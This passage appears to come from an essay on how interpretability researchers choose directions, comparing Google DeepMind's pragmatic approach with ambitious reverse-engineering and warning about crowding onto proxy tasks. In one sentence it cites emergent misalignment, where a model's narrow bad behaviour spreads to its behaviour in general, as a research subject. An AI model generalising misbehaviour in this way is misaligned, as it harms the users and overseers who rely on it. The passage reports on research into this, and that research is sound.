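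There is little evidence so far that researchers have crowded into the pragmatic approach. In its post, Google DeepMind wrote that most people in the field did not seem to take this approach, though it found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* opposed the approach four days later, defending the goal of full understanding. It had 168 points from readers in a saved copy of the forum page, while Google DeepMind's companion piece on promising research areas had 66. Barez and colleagues describe six research programmes, including the pragmatic and ambitious ones, and prefer none of them overall. The other four study how abilities form during training, try to predict and shape that process, train models to explain themselves, or automate the analysis. This is a wider range than Potts remembers from 2024, although the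 survey does not show how many people work on each programme.

Researchers who start with prompts and probes, rather than commit to a single method, should discover sooner when a new technique is no better. They could still crowd onto the same few proxy tasks or models, and success on those tasks might not carry over to the dangers they are meant to represent. The advice to choose neglected subjects also becomes less useful as more people follow it. Google DeepMind gives the example of emergent misalignment, in which one narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads to a model's behaviour in general. The subject attracted so much attention that anyone with an idea for a follow-up could expect others to have the same one.

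Repeating a count like Rigg's each year could show this kind of crowding if the count recorded each project's task and model as well as its method.
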